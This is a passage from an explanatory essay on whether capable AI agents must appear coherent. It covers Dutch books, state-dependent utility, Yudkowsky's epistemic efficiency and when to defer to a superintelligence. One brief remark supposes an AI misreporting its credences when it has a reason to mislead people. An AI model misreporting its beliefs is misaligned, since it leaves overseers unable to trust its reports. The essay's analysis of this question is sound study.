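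This looks incoherent because no utility for $5 million can justify both moves. We can set the utility of winning nothing to 0 and of winning $1 million to 1, call the utility of $5 million v, and ignore the cent because it is so small. Moving to B makes sense only if 0.09 × v is more than 0.10, so v has to be more than 10/9, or about 1.11. Moving back to A makes sense only if 1 is more than 0.9 × v, so v has to be less than 10/9.

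Both conditions assume that the agent still gives B a 0.9 chance of winning when it is offered the switch back after the first die comes up 9. But suppose the agent believes that the person running the game can foresee the second die and is on its side. After a 9, it expects this person to offer the switch back every time the second die will come up 0, which makes B lose, and four times in nine otherwise. It therefore expects the offer half the time overall.

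The offer is now evidence. The agent's credence that B would win falls to 0.8 if the offer comes and rises to 1.0 if it doesn't. These average to 0.9, the agent's prior credence, so it has followed conditionalization exactly. Now let $5 million have a utility of 1.2.

| | Credence that B would win | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first roll | 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
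| First die is 9, offer made | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| First die is 9, no offer | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Before the first roll B is better, so the agent pays to move the switch, and after the offer A is better, so it pays to move it back. The differences in value are 0.008 and 0.04 on a scale where a million dollars is worth 1, so either is well worth a cent.

The agent can foresee all of this and still have reason to pay the first cent, because the offer to switch back might not come. Suppose it moves to B and plans to accept any such offer. After a 9, it has an even chance of ending up with a certain million, which it values at 1, and an even chance of a certain five million, which it values at 1.2. The average is 1.1, and a 9 comes up one time in ten, so the plan is worth 0.11, compared with 0.10 for leaving the switch alone.

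Suppose the observer has tested the dice and knows that they are fair and that nobody can foresee how they will land. The observer can then say that the agent is wrong about what the offer means, but an agent can be wrong and still be coherent. To show that the agent is incoherent, the observer has to use the agent's own credences, and these stay at 0.9 after the offer only if the agent also knows that the dice are fair and the offer is uninformative. In that case B is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 after the first 9, and the agent shouldn't pay to leave it. So the observer can reject the agent's story only by assuming something about what the agent knows.

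### Behaviour that no beliefs will excuse

Economists have studied how much behaviour this kind of excuse can explain. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) considers an analyst who sees a sequence of actions and knows the agent's utility function, but doesn't know what the agent believed at the start or learned along the way. In one example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. Investing in both rounds returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they don't.

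| | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions are good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditions are bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests and then pulls back loses 1 in either case, when she could have had 0 by doing nothing. She resembles someone who pays twice to leave a switch where it was. But she may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second. If she starts with even odds and expects to learn the truth before the second round, investing gives her an equal chance of gaining 2 or losing 1. Her average gain is 0.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

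De Oliveira and Lamba prove that the analyst cannot rationalize a sequence of actions exactly when it is "truly dominated". This means that a single rule for acting differently would have left the agent better off along that sequence whatever the state of the world, without leaving it worse off anywhere else. What the rule recommends at each step may depend only on what has happened by then.

No such rule exists for the executive. "Don't invest" would have saved her 1, but when she first invests, she has acted exactly like an executive who will invest again. The rule would stop both, and it would cost the second executive 2 if conditions were good.

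In another of their examples, no beliefs can justify the agent's behaviour. A firm can bet on either of two technologies, and earns 5 if it picks the better one and 3 if it picks the worse. It can also wait before choosing, but then its earnings shrink. If waiting costs a quarter of the earnings, the firm can earn at most 3.75. It could have expected 4 by tossing a coin immediately, whichever technology was better, so it should not wait, whatever it believes about the technologies. If waiting costs only a tenth, a firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn which technology is better should wait, because it can then expect 4.5. Beliefs can't justify waiting if it costs more than a fifth of the earnings.

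So some behaviour is incoherent whatever the agent believes. But the analyst in this model knows the agent's utility function, has a complete list of the ways the world might be, and knows what every action would earn in each of them. If the firm thinks a rival might pay 10 to anyone who waits, we have to add that possibility to the list, and then waiting can make sense at any cost. The parking meter example worked the same way, because the AI's prior included a kind of meter that an observer would never have thought to list.

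The model also assumes that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what it does. The switch violates this assumption, because an agent that had never switched wouldn't be offered a switch back. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the result to cases where information does depend on earlier actions. The test is modified, but the analyst can still rationalize the choices if and only if they are not "surely dominated".

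Observing many agents further limits which behaviour can count as rational. De Oliveira and Lamba calculate that if many executives face the same investment decision, at most two thirds can rationally invest and then pull back. Each one who pulls back loses 1 and each one who continues gains at most 2, so if more than two thirds pulled back, the group would lose money overall and the investment wouldn't have been worth starting.

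This bound depends on the executives' expectations being right on average. Suppose conditions were bad for every project, but every executive had initially thought good and bad conditions equally likely. All of them would invest and then pull back, each acting sensibly given her beliefs. An observer couldn't tell from their actions alone whether they were irrational or badly calibrated.

### Trading beliefs against desires

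The Dutch book argument infers an agent's credences from the prices it will pay for bets, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether the claim it is betting on is true or false.

Suppose Dan lives on a hill and Eve lives beside a river. Each will pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the river floods this year. Dan has a credence of 0.5 in a flood, and a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not it floods. Eve's credence is 0.2, but she would have repairs to pay for, so a dollar would be worth four times as much to her after a flood.

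| | Credence | Value of a dollar | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, flood | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dan, no flood | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eve, flood | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Eve, no flood | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

A bet on the flood moves money between the world where the river floods and the world where it doesn't. The decision to accept it depends on how the credence in one world times the value of a dollar there compares with the same product for the other world. For both Dan and Eve the two products are equal, so they will accept and refuse exactly the same bets about the flood, and an observer can't distinguish them by offering more bets of this kind. The observer could equally well assign Eve a credence of 0.01, provided a dollar was worth 99 times as much to her after a flood.

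Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. Edi Karni has studied how it makes credences hard to infer from choices, as have Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in joint work. Even if an observer rules out strange beliefs, strange desires may still make the behaviour coherent.

This can happen with the Allais switch. Even if we establish that the agent knows the dice are fair and that the offer to switch back tells it nothing, we are still assuming that winning nothing is always equally bad. An agent might mind it much more after turning down a certain million than if it had never had the offer. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of −1 after a refused offer and 0 otherwise, and the other utilities stay the same. Once the offer comes, staying at B is worth 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.98, which is less than the 1 from the certain million, so the agent pays to switch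 back. Beforehand, if it expects the offer half the time, moving to B is worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.08) = 0.104, which is still better than the 0.10 from not moving. The agent therefore pays both cents again, but this time all its beliefs can be true.

This kind of regret and the belief in a friendly operator who can foresee dice would lead the agent to make the same two payments, though many people would find the regret easier to accept. If we assume that an AI has good beliefs, we can rule out the belief in the operator but not the regret, so to find the agent incoherent we would also need to know something about what it wants.

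### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Preferring the simplest explanation is a poor way to rule out these stories, however contrived they seem, even though scientists often use it when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for the case of an AI that watches a person and tries to work out what the person wants. Here people are watching the AI, but the mathematics is the same.

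They split an agent into two parts. The reward function states how good each action is in each situation. The planner is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

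Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether simplicity could narrow down the possible explanations. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A reward function and a planner together determine the agent's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some useless explanations come very close to this minimum. In one, the agent wants nothing and is wired to act as it does. In another, which is Shah's recipe again, it wants at every moment to do exactly what it is doing. A realistic account of what someone wants and where their reasoning goes wrong would take a longer program, so a rule that favours short programs will tend not to select it.

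Simplicity also fails to separate an explanation from its opposite. If we reverse both the true reward function and the true planner, the agent wants the opposite of what we thought and pursues it as badly as possible. Its behaviour is unchanged, and the program that describes it is only slightly longer. For example, a chess player who wins every game may want to win and be very good at chess, or may want to lose and be very bad at losing, though nobody takes the second explanation seriously.

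The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result holds in any "reasonable" language, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Ngo ran into the same problem with priors.

The shortest explanation for the behaviour of the agent at the switch might be that it is built to press the switch once before the first roll and once after a 9. We can't tell from this whether the agent trusts the operator, dreads regret or has made a mistake. To choose between these, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about an agent's wants or reasoning that observation alone can't provide. They think people already share some, since we often agree about when another person is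 being irrational. The assumption that a capable AI's beliefs are at least as good as ours would also be normative.

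## What it would mean for an AI's beliefs to be at least as good as ours

The AI at the parking meter gave each coin an even chance of releasing $10. Anyone familiar with parking meters could have said beforehand that this was too high. If an AI's beliefs were at least as good as ours, we shouldn't be able to correct them so easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who wrote much of Arbital, turned this idea into a definition in its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you can't predict "directional biases" in its estimates there.

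We can write this as a formula. Let X be some quantity, x the agent's estimate of it, and K anything else you know. The agent is efficient relative to you if

E(X | the agent's estimate is x, and K) = x

where E is your own expectation, an average weighted by your credences, as in expected utility. Once you have heard the agent's estimate, your best estimate is the same number, and nothing else you know would make you raise or lower it. The formula also covers credences, if we count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, as the Brier score does.

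Bias here means the average error, not the most likely one. A credence of 0.1 will probably turn out too high, since the claim is probably false. But frequent small errors in one direction and rare large ones in the other can cancel out, as with Dawid's forecaster.

Efficiency is relative to an observer. Ben, who gave rain a credence of 0.5 every day, is efficient relative to someone who knows only that it rains on half of all days, but not relative to Ana, who has seen the weather map. Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient", without naming an observer, if nobody can predict its errors or improve on its strategies in any domain. He thinks such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent.

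The formula also rules out some incoherence. Suppose you can see that the agent has a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A. If you are coherent, your own credences in the two claims sum to 1, so they can't both be 0.6. You may not know which of the agent's credences is too high, but you know that their sum is too high by 0.2. The formula rules out only inconsistencies that you can recognize. If two of the agent's credences conflict because of a theorem that nobody has proved, the agent can still be efficient relative to everyone alive.

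### A calibrated AI that you can still correct

Suppose an AI forecasts whether each parcel from a depot will arrive by noon. It gives half the parcels a 0.7 chance and the other half a 0.1 chance. Two drivers split each group equally. You know which driver has each parcel, but the AI doesn't.

| AI's forecast | On time with first driver | On time with second driver | On time overall |
|---|---|---|---|
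| 0.7 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, but it isn't efficient relative to you. When it assigns a probability of 0.7 and you know that the first driver has the parcel, your credence should be 0.8. If the AI was willing to buy or sell $100 tickets on these parcels at $70 each, you could buy tickets on the first driver's parcels and sell tickets on the second driver's, making an average of $10 per ticket. This isn't a Dutch book, because you would lose money on some of the tickets, and the AI's credences may still be coherent.

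The AI is also much more accurate than you would be without it. If you knew only which driver had each parcel, you would give a probability of 0.45 to each of the first driver's parcels and 0.35 to each of the second's.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| You, knowing only the driver | 0.2375 |
| The AI | 0.1500 |
| The AI's forecasts, corrected for the driver | 0.1450 |

An AI can be calibrated, and more accurate than you are, without being efficient. But if you regard an AI as efficient, you also expect it to be calibrated and at least as accurate as you are. Your best estimate after hearing its forecast is the forecast itself, so you expect its 0.7 forecasts to come true 70 per cent of the time, and you can't expect to get a better Brier score than it does.

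Omniscience is a much stronger property than efficiency. An omniscient AI would assign a credence of 1 to every parcel that was going to arrive by noon and 0 to every other parcel. An efficient AI could keep assigning 0.7 to each parcel, as long as nobody knew anything that would help tell which ones would be late.

It is easy to think you can correct a forecaster when you can't. With only ten parcels per driver, a gap of two or more parcels, such as eight on time against six, would appear about 46 per cent of the time even if every parcel had a 0.7 chance of arriving on time. Someone who also sorted the parcels by weekday, weight and postcode would probably find several such gaps. Yudkowsky's definition refers to errors you can predict *systematically*, so the pattern has to continue in forecasts you haven't yet checked.

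### Stars, share prices and companies

Arbital's first example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, but we shouldn't expect to be able to predict that it will overestimate by 10 per cent. Any reasoning that led us to that prediction would also be available to the superintelligence, which could correct its estimate accordingly. Its estimate could still be wrong by much more than 10 per cent, as long as we couldn't predict the direction of the error.

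This argument works for reasoning but not for private information. Suppose the AI's data came from a telescope that makes every star look slightly too bright, and only the engineer who maintains it knows this. She might well be able to predict the direction of the AI's error, however intelligent the AI was. Efficiency also requires that the AI can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. If the AI never considered the true possibility but we sometimes did, we could predict better than it did.

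Yudkowsky's main real-world comparison is with share prices. The efficient markets hypothesis holds, roughly, that prices already reflect the information available to traders. He applies it to the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and argues that nobody can reliably predict 10 per cent changes in their share prices over a month. The market can be wrong, and prices sometimes fall sharply, but people can't reliably predict when. He recommends being at least as sceptical of someone who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates as of an uncle who boasts that he predicted the rise of General Motors.

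Here too, the average error is what matters. Some traders earn a small, steady income by selling options, contracts that can cost the seller a great deal if prices move far enough. These traders may seem to have found a predictable error in the market until they lose everything they have made in one bad month. After an evening playing a trading game, a reader of Yudkowsky's article described a similar feeling that any particular bet might make money, because the market might well be wrong, but that betting at all would lose money on average.

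The comparison holds best for heavily traded shares, short periods and public information. An executive who knows about an unannounced merger can often predict which way the share price will move. Over longer periods, investors expect shares to rise as a reward for the risk of holding them, so even an efficient price isn't quite a forecast of the future price.

A more serious limitation of the market comparison is that an AI may lack the mechanism by which markets correct errors. A trader who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. But noticing that an AI's estimate is too low doesn't change the estimate. The comparison therefore helps explain what efficiency is, but it gives little reason to expect it in an AI. A stronger reason would have to come from how the AI learns and reasons.

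Companies show what can happen when this mechanism is missing. According to Arbital, a company's share price often rises as soon as it drops a chief executive or policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Investors could price the mistake into the shares, but they couldn't profit from correcting it, so it persisted. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that corporations aren't superintelligences. It also shows that a company can have thousands of capable people and a great deal of money and still be inefficient.

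### Instrumental efficiency, and the chess engine

The company's mistake was a bad decision, so it falls under a companion property, instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and we can think of another plan that would produce more paperclips, we should expect the prediction to be wrong. If the AI follows the first plan anyway, either that plan was better than it looked or ours had a flaw we missed.

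An ordinary person playing against a modern chess program is in roughly this situation. If the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the person should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks. A good explanation of the program's move is that it gave the program the best chance of winning, never that the program likes to move its pawn. A grandmaster with hours to study the position, however, might be right to call the move a mistake. When Yudkowsky wrote, programs were already far better than any human player, but he didn't think they were so good that every apparent mistake had to be a strong move.

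The comparison is also easier in chess because everyone knows the program's goal. If the agent that pays twice to leave a switch where it started is instrumentally efficient, we can rule out a mistake, but we still don't know its goal.

### When to adopt someone else's credences

Philosophers have studied the similar question of when you should adopt a human expert's opinion as your own. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) cites Haim Gaifman's 1988 definition, which says that someone is an expert for you if learning their credence is enough to make you adopt it. For example, if you treat your weather app as an expert, and it unexpectedly reports a 30 per cent chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday, your credence becomes 0.3. In symbols, P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x.

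This is the efficiency formula with the K removed. By this definition, the parcel AI is an expert for you until you find out who is driving.

Real experts are rarely perfectly calibrated, but Roussos argues that it can still be reasonable to treat them as if they were. We know that their credences don't quite match the frequencies, but not how they differ, so we should still expect to do better with their numbers than with our own. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that an expert's errors give us a reason to change her estimate only if we know something about their direction.

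The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished between experts who simply have more information than you and experts who are better at working out what the information supports. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser a "guru" if you defer completely to the way she responds to evidence. If you have evidence that a guru lacks, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she had it too, rather than simply copy her opinion.

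We can find out what is wrong with the parcel AI by showing it the delivery records and telling it who is driving. If it changes its forecasts to 0.8 for the first driver and 0.6 for the second, its judgement was good and it only lacked some facts. If it keeps forecasting 0.7, we have found a flaw in its reasoning, or at least information that we can use and it can't. "At least as good as ours" could therefore describe the AI's current beliefs, or the beliefs it would have after hearing what we know. A good reasoner could meet the second standard while failing the first, and an observer can often help it meet both by sharing information.

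### Experts who are better than you but not beyond correction

A further difficulty is that experts sometimes doubt their own expertise. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why you can't simply copy such an expert. Suppose you want to adopt whatever credences the evidence supports, and an AI is only 70 per cent sure that its own credences are the right ones. On the assumption that they are right, you must be certain that they are. But if you copied all of the AI's credences, you would be only 70 per cent sure of it.

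One popular solution is to adopt the credences that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose a coin has landed, and the expert gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever side is up and 0.8 to the other. If she knew about this pattern and learned that her credence in heads was 0.2, she could infer that the coin had landed heads. You would satisfy the rule by agreeing with that inference, even though her actual credences favour the wrong side every time and your own credence of 0.5 would be more accurate.

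Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision you might face using her credences rather than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to making your estimate of any quantity at least t whenever you learn only that hers is at least t. It is also equivalent to expecting her to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

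This kind of deference can allow for correction. *Local Trust*, a post explaining some of these results, describes a weather forecaster called Alice.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day in 15 | always |
| 0.75 | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 day in 5 | never |

If you know these frequencies but haven't heard Alice's forecast, your credence in rain is 0.4. Forecasting 0.4 every day would give you a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than Alice's score of about 0.146. Suppose someone offers a ticket for $72 that pays $100 if it rains. You would refuse it on your own, but Alice would buy it whenever her credence was 0.75 or 1. It rains on 75 per cent of those days, so you would gain an average of $3 on each ticket she bought for you. You should therefore prefer to let her decide.

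But you can do better if you hear Alice's forecast first, because you know that one of her four credences is too high, even though she is a much better forecaster than you are. When she says 0.75, it rains only 70 per cent of the time, so the ticket is worth $70 and buying it for $72 loses you $2 on average. When she says 1, buying it gains you $28. If you buy only on the days when she is certain, you earn about $1.87 per day on average, including the days without a ticket, compared with $1.20 if you leave every decision to her.

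This can happen because you defer to Alice only about rain. You know more than she does about how reliable her forecasts are. If you deferred to her on every question, and she had no doubts about her own credences, you would have to adopt her 0.75 exactly. We are likely to be in the first situation with any AI that knows more than we do about some subjects and less about others.

According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Alice's beliefs about rain are also more accurate than ours, which is a good reason to prefer her opinion to the one we would have formed alone, but not to ignore what we know about her mistakes. We would have nothing to add only if the superintelligence were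 also efficient relative to us.

Bostrom's rule also requires us to know what the superintelligence believes. The formulas in this section all refer to an agent's actual credences, but we usually have only what the agent tells us. If an AI has a reason to mislead us, a reported credence of 0.7 may not be evidence that its actual credence is 0.7.

### Does the threshold matter?

In the comments on Arbital's article, one reader objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to people roughly means being smarter than they are in every way, whereas we usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. The reader thought that crossing this threshold would fundamentally change only how hard it is for people to do anything useful, not the safety problem or the economic value of AI. Efficiency would be sufficient for many interesting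 things but necessary for almost none. The reader also thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way made the safety problem *easier*.

Yudkowsky agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. But he thought it very plausible that a system with enough cognitive power would be efficient, and he found the idea useful as a short reply to people who predict that a powerful AI will believe or do something that a person could easily improve on. He also said that an AI that was efficient in no domain wouldn't be relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This seems to conflict with his article, which describes chess programs that are better than every human player but still make some moves that strong players can recognize as mistakes.

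Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* likewise lists efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for abilities such as anticipating any tactic a human has thought of. A commenter there points out that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard because an AI isn't yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

The objection seems right about danger and usefulness, since an AI could be very dangerous or very useful while making some errors that we could predict. But the threshold matters for detecting incoherence. If an AI is more accurate than we are on most subjects, it may still believe that the next coin will make the parking meter pay out, and that belief would make its behaviour coherent. If it is efficient relative to us about parking meters, we can rule that belief out and look for another explanation. For this purpose, it doesn't need to know much about anything except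 parking meters.

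## The argument that a capable AI would have better beliefs and appear coherent

The definition of efficiency gives us no reason to expect any real AI to be efficient about anything. In his articles on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives two arguments that might supply a reason. He argues first that we shouldn't expect to predict the direction of errors in a very capable AI's beliefs, and second that we shouldn't expect to predict coherence violations in its behaviour.

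### Why its errors might be unpredictable

In Arbital's example of the hydrogen atoms in a star, the argument about beliefs takes up only a couple of sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If we can predict the direction of the AI's error, we do so by reasoning from some information.
2. The AI has the same information and can follow the same reasoning.
3. Following it would show the AI that its estimate was off, and by how much.
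4. The AI would rather have an accurate estimate, so it would make the correction.
5. Therefore, once it has settled on an estimate, we can't predict the direction of any remaining error.

Suppose an AI predicts how long building projects will take, and we notice that they usually take 10 per cent longer than it predicts. When it predicts 50 weeks, we expect 55. But the AI can look at the same records and multiply by 1.1 as easily as we can. Once it does, it will predict 55 weeks itself, and we will no longer be able to improve its prediction by making that correction.

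The first premise is hard to dispute, because a lucky guess isn't a prediction. The second fails if we know something the AI doesn't, like the engineer who knew that her telescope made stars look too bright, but we can often fix that by telling the AI what we know. A harder problem is that the AI may not have followed all the reasoning it is able to follow. Someone could compare its estimates with the season, the contractor, the price of steel and a million other things, and no reasoner can check them all. We need to find only one pattern that the AI hasn't looked for, and there are billions of us. A much more capable AI would choose its checks better and make far more of them, which is a good reason to expect predictable errors to be rare but doesn't rule them out.

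The third premise assumes that an AI that understands our reasoning will also accept it. The AI at the parking meter could understand our argument that meters exist to collect money and that thousands of people have put coins into them and got nothing back. But because it was certain from the start that this meter would eventually pay out, it would treat those people's experience as evidence only about other meters. It would still give the next coin an even chance of producing a payout, and it would still be coherent.

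An AI doesn't need to share our prior to avoid this, as long as it gives the truth some credence and gets enough evidence. Suppose the AI had started with a credence of one in a billion that the meter would never pay. Each failed coin halves the combined probability of the remaining ways the meter could pay, so after 30 coins that probability is about the same as the probability of "never". After 32 coins, the chance that the next one will release $10 is below one in ten, and the AI stops. A very bad prior would have cost it only $32. But if the AI had to make a single large decision before seeing any coins fail, it would have no chance to correct that prior. The third premise is therefore most convincing where the AI has had plenty of feedback. Elsewhere, accepting the premise requires assuming that the AI weighs evidence at least as well as we do, which is close to what the argument is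 supposed to show.

The fourth premise is less safe than it first seems. False beliefs usually get in the way of what an agent wants, but the AI at the meter wants money and still sees no reason to change its beliefs, because it expects every coin to be a good investment. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. The pressure to correct such a belief has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the owner who supplies the coins or from a training process that rewards profit. Some people dispute that training rewards accurate beliefs, particularly those who expect it to produce overconfident AI.

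### A short proof that assumes its conclusion

A reader of Arbital's article on efficiency suggested that we could prove the conclusion from just two assumptions:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Superintelligences are, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions.

If people could predict some remaining error in a superintelligence's estimates, then by the second assumption the superintelligence could predict it too. It would then know that it was biased, which is impossible by the first assumption. So people can't predict any such error.

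The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption rules out very little. A coherent agent always expects its own errors to average to zero, so it can't knowingly be biased, however bad its beliefs are. Even the AI at the parking meter satisfies this assumption.

The argument therefore depends entirely on the second assumption, that we can't improve on the AI's prediction of its own error. If that prediction is always zero, the assumption means that our best prediction is also zero. This is the definition of efficiency, so the second assumption restates the conclusion.

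If a superintelligence has to be better than people at every task, including this one, then it is efficient by definition, but that doesn't tell us whether an AI that somebody builds will be a superintelligence. If it only has to be better on average, the proof fails. For example, an AI might find 95 of the 100 mistakes in a set of its estimates, while people find 40, including two that the AI missed. People could then correct those two mistakes, even though the AI is far better than they are at finding its own mistakes.

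The longer argument is more useful because its premises can be true in one domain and false in another. We have good reason to expect efficiency when the AI has our information, has had a lot of feedback, and would lose something by being wrong, but much less when any of these is missing.

### Why optimized agents might appear coherent

Yudkowsky's argument about behaviour, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, starts from what incoherence costs. By optimization he means any process that changes a system so that it does better by some standard. This could be training, redesign by programmers, competition with other systems, or changes that the AI makes to itself. The argument has four premises:

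1. Coherence violations correspond to dominated behaviour, such as paying for taxis around a circle of cities.
2. A powerful AI will have undergone strong and general optimization.
3. Such optimization removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
4. If people can predict a violation in advance, a better alternative is cheap to find.
5. Therefore, we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any particular coherence violation in a powerful AI.

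No one needs to know or care about the axioms of probability, as long as the agent, its programmers or its training process detects that $150 is gone and the agent is back in Berkeley.

Yudkowsky concludes only that we can't *predict* violations. He accepts that no real agent could avoid them all, because perfect coherence would take too much computation, as his example of the theorem and its lemma shows. Suppose the agent gives the theorem, A, a credence of 0.3 at 9:00. At 9:05 someone asks it about "A and B", and it says 0.6 because the lemma, B, suggests a proof of A. By then its credence in A has risen to, say, 0.65, so it breaks no rule at either moment, but it has changed its mind without any new outside evidence.

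A bookmaker who knew about the lemma could make money from this. At 9:00 he buys a $100 ticket on A from the agent for $30, and at 9:05 he sells the agent a $100 ticket on "A and B" for $60.

| Agent's gain or loss | A and B both true | Only A true | A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, sold for $30 | −$70 | −$70 | +$30 |
| Ticket on "A and B", bought for $60 | +$40 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Total | −$30 | −$130 | −$30 |

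Yudkowsky considers two versions of the claim that are consistent with this example. In the first, agents strictly obey some weaker standard of coherence, designed for reasoners who can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. He finds this plausible but points out that it leaves a large gap, because we don't know what the standard is. The second is about prediction. If people can foresee the jump from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent can too, and could have thought of the lemma before it answered the first question. He recommends relying on this second version for any practical purpose.

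But we can easily predict some violations that the agent would find very hard to avoid. Suppose you secretly choose two large prime numbers and multiply them together, which takes a computer an instant. You give the agent the product and ask how likely it is that the smaller prime factor ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the agent says 0.25. To do better it would have to factorize the product, and if the primes are large enough, nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. You then show the agent the smaller prime, which does end in 7, and ask how likely it is that the smaller factor ends in 7 *and* that this number divides the product. After a quick division the agent says something close to 1, and you could have predicted both answers in advance.

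This is the telescope problem with a calculation in place of an observation. Yudkowsky could reply that your second question gave the agent a valuable hint, and that a sensible standard for limited reasoners would treat a hint like evidence. That seems right, but nobody has worked out that standard. The agent can at least protect its money by refusing to bet on factors with the person who chose the number. The fourth premise is safest if we limit it to violations we could predict from what we and the agent both know.

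### The exceptions Yudkowsky grants

Yudkowsky lists several ways his argument could fail. One is that some incoherence may be too harmless to be worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. An AI that runs a warehouse might give inconsistent answers about the colours of dinosaurs, and training that measured deliveries would never fix them. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), therefore restates the conclusion as a claim that people won't notice any *exploitable* failures. This restriction matters to anyone testing an AI, because wrong answers to most questions we could ask would not disadvantage the AI.

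Optimization might also be strong enough to produce a powerful agent but fail to remove one particular kind of incoherence. Training can't cover every situation, so an agent that behaves consistently in familiar situations might behave inconsistently in a new one. Yudkowsky adds that this incoherence would persist only if the agent also missed it while improving itself.

Another exception concerns the premise that a powerful AI will have undergone strong and general optimization. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that the practical ways of building a powerful AI tend to involve a lot of optimization, and that an AI that became powerful without it would probably optimize itself afterwards. For neither argument to apply, somebody would have to create intelligence by brute force, using large amounts of computing power on known algorithms, and then stop the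 result from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky gave the premise a probability of 75 per cent.

It isn't obvious what would count as a counterexample. A known algorithm may itself be the product of careful optimization, like the standard methods for finding the shortest route through a network. Today's large neural networks are also an unclear case, because their developers apply a lot of computing power to known methods, but those methods optimize the neural network.

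The 75 per cent matters because the argument needs all four premises to be true. If the other three each had a probability of 0.9 and all four were independent, the chance that all were true would be only about 0.55. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Yudkowsky thought a plan for building AI safely shouldn't depend on the AI becoming coherent unless the plan had other safeguards.

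He also allows that there might be something better than probability theory and expected utility, which a superintelligence would discover and we would see as incoherent. Humans haven't been around long enough to rule this out. But this possibility hardly affects what we can predict. To foresee a specific violation, we would have to know what the better theory was, and that theory would have to lead the agent to do something like pay to travel in circles.

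Even if an observer can't predict any particular violation, it doesn't follow that they should treat the agent as coherent. Yudkowsky mentions this step and says that he doesn't see a relevant case where it would fail, but an ordinary book may be one. After a good proofreader has finished with a long book, you would be wrong to bet that any particular page has a misprint, but you should still expect a few somewhere in the book. In the same way, an observer who collects ten thousand answers from an AI might reasonably expect some of them to conflict, without being able to say beforehand which ones.

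### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the premise that coherence violations correspond to dominated behaviour. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the results that writers on AI safety usually cite and finds that none shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with four axioms but isn't about domination. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility, but it assumes that the agent can rank all the options.

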